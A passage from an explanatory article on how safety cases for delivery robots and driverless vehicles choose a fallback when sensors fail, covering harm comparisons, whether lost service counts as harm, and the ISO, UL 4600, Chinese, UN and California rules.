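The comparison uses invented estimates of harm. An injury to a pedestrian who trips over the robot or is hit by it counts as 5, and a crash involving a car counts as 100. Each minute, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody trips over the stationary robot, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the half-blind robot hits somebody, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that its presence in the road causes a car crash.

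| Where the lidar fails | Expected harm if the robot stops at once | Expected harm if it continues slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Crossing | 1.0 | 0.02 |

Continuing causes ten times as much harm as halting on the pavement, but halting causes about 50 times as much harm as continuing on the crossing. Continuing remains the better default on the crossing even under a fairly large change in the assumptions. If a passer-by carried the stopped robot to the pavement after one minute, halting would still cause about three times as much harm.

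The safety case should therefore record a default for each place, together with the conditions under which it applies.

| Position | Default | Evidence needed | When the argument no longer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Stop and call staff | Stopping tests, and enough width for people to pass | The robot blocks the pavement |
| Dropped kerb | Back away slowly, then stop | A clear path behind the robot | Somebody is standing behind it |
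| Crossing | Continue at 0.5 m/s to the far kerb, then stop | Tests on crossings with the lidar switched off | The ultrasonic sensors fail too |

The dropped kerb needs its own entry because a robot that stops there can trap someone in the road. In Pittsburgh in 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, reported that a delivery robot standing on the ramp kept her from getting off the street as the traffic light changed.

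The right default now depends on the robot's position, so the case needs a further claim that the robot can determine its position without the lidar. A robot that is still at the near kerb but calculates that it is halfway across would drive blind into the road. A motion sensor could detect the drop as the robot leaves the kerb, and the wheels could measure the distance from there. Wheel slip on a wet road would be a defeater for this claim.

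The crossing default also affects when the robot may set off. A 9-metre crossing takes 6 seconds at normal speed but up to 18 at the reduced speed. If pedestrians have 20 seconds to cross, a robot that reserves time for a failure can enter only in the first 2 seconds, rather than the first 14, so it will often have to wait for the next signal.

### Does lost service count as harm?

Some people treat availability as a commercial matter that should not influence a safety case. A company loses money whenever its vehicles stop, so if lost service counts as harm, the company has a reason to exaggerate it. The 2026 rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* make a similar distinction for driverless lorries, which may take an alternate route only if they need to keep moving for safety, and not for a commercial reason.

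Others reply that lost service can injure people, and cite ambulances blocked by stopped robotaxis. This example is weak support for their claim, because the harm comes from the obstruction rather than the lost service. A robotaxi parked in its depot carries no passengers either, but it doesn't block an ambulance. A safety case that excludes availability can therefore still count the blocked ambulance in *S*, the expected harm of halting.

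Travellers who switch to a riskier form of transport are a better test. In 2005 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, decided not to require child seats for infants on aircraft, because parents would have had to buy another ticket and some would have driven instead. Thomas Newman and colleagues had estimated in 2003 that such a rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. Extra road deaths would exceed the deaths prevented if more than about 5 to 10% of the families switched to driving.

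The same reasoning can apply to a robotaxi company deciding whether to suspend service in a storm. Suppose that, in the storm, robotaxis would cause 5 injuries per million trips, human-driven cars 8, and buses 0.5. If, without the service, 60% of passengers would go by human-driven car, 10% would take the bus, and 30% would stay at home, suspending it would lead to 4.85 injuries per million intended trips, almost the same as the 5 from continuing.

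A company would conclude that suspension adds 3 injuries if it assumed that every passenger would drive instead, while a critic who assumed that they would all stay at home would conclude that it prevents all 5. To settle the matter, they need evidence of what passengers do during a suspension, which the company could collect after earlier ones.

### The same people and the same period

These comparisons are misleading when the two risks cover different people. If a company counts injuries to everyone when its cars continue, but only injuries to passengers when they halt, it leaves out drivers behind the cars and patients in ambulances they block, so halting looks safer than it is. Continuing looks too safe if the company leaves pedestrians out of that risk.

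The period the calculation covers matters as much. If the robot's designers counted only the second it spends braking, stopping on the crossing would seem almost harmless, because nearly all the danger comes in the 20 minutes that follow. When they calculate the harm of continuing, they also have to include the wait on the far pavement, which accounts for about half the total.

Developers also tend to measure the risk of halting per halt and the risk of continuing per kilometre, and the two can't be compared until both are expressed per kilometre. If one halt in 10,000 injures somebody, a car that halts every 1,000 km causes 0.1 injuries per million km by halting, while a car that halts every 50 km causes 2.

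Measured this way, injuries from lost service belong in the safety case if the evidence for them is as good as the evidence for collisions, but lost revenue does not. The case should also show the harm to each group separately, since a pedestrian hit by a car with incomplete sensing gains nothing from its passengers' safer journey. The availability argument is weakest where the company could have avoided the choice by fitting a spare sensor or hiring more recovery staff.

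### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as the robot's dead lidar. It requires engineers to specify a safe state if one can prevent the hazard, and to compare the time needed to reach it with the *fault-tolerant time interval*. This interval is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acted. In the pavement example, it is about two seconds, and the robot needs 1.3 seconds to reach its safe state. If a system can't reach its safe state in time, engineers must specify an emergency operation that keeps it safe until it can, such as the slow drive to the far kerb.

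ISO 21448 applies when rain or low sun blinds a lidar that is otherwise working. Developers have to search for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, including needless braking, and show that the remaining risk meets criteria they have set. Brettin and colleagues point out that the standard's definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify who or what brings the vehicle into that condition. The safety case should specify this, because a stop that depends on a remote operator needs different evidence from one that the vehicle makes alone.

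UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. Philip Koopman was its principal author. The standard lists topics for the case to address, including degraded operation and the risks of the fallback itself, but does not prescribe a design or a maximum risk.

UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements tied to particular claims. For the delivery robot, one might be the share of recoveries that take more than 20 minutes. If the indicator crosses its limit, the company has to re-examine the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. The re-examination guards against relying on a safety case that was sound when written but no longer matches what happens on the street.

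ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are for road vehicles, so a robot maker would be borrowing from them.

### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, on 30 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and excludes automated parking. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, manufacturers will have to keep a safety file, and their systems must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Under that requirement, a stop in a live lane would be hard to defend if such a driver could have reached the shoulder.

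The draft completed on 16 June addressed the kind of failure reported in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技 reports that the draft required the driving system to control the car with its own onboard equipment, rather than leave the problem to remote staff, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode confirms only that the standard as issued covers remote assistance.

### The UN regulation

The UN vehicle forum approved its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions, each for the members of a different treaty. Regulation 185 was still pending in early December. The United Nations notified members of the relevant treaty on 30 July, and the regulation will enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United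 Nations, 2026).

The other version, a global technical regulation, does not take effect on its own. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and can decline by giving its reasons in writing.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describes both versions as relying less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and on-road monitoring. This leaves much of the choice of fallback to the manufacturer. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The guidance gives examples ranging from stopping in lane to driving to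 the nearest parking spot. It will not be binding, and it cannot be finally adopted until after a review in January 2027.

UN Regulation 157 gives numerical limits for the stop, whereas a manufacturer working under Regulation 185 will have to justify more of its own numbers. The authority that reviews those numbers will need enough expertise to find the defeaters.

### California's 2026 rules

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, with some parts effective immediately and others phased in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company applying to deploy driverless vehicles must describe how they respond outside their operational design domain, what happens if the communication link fails, and who does what once a vehicle has stopped. It must also describe how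 a vehicle with a failed driving system comes to a controlled stop, including how it moves a safe distance from the traffic lanes where practicable and which systems let it continue until it reaches a suitable place.

The company submits a description of its safety case, not all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, and that no single standard exists for the department to impose. Companies must state which standards and methods they used. A defeater may therefore be in a test report that the department never receives, although the department can ask for more information and consult outside experts.

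Companies have to report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, so the department can partly check a claim that halts are rare against those reports. It can also limit the size of a fleet, which limits how many vehicles can halt at once. Since 1 July, companies applying to deploy light driverless vehicles have had to certify that staff will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds and that the company will direct its fleet out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message.

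Much of this does not apply to the pavement robot. China's standard covers passenger and goods vehicles, and UN working groups have concluded that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Some local governments have written their own rules. Those in Shenzhen's Longgang district, in effect since 20 July 2026, require companies to test driverless delivery vehicles before a pilot and to supervise them remotely.
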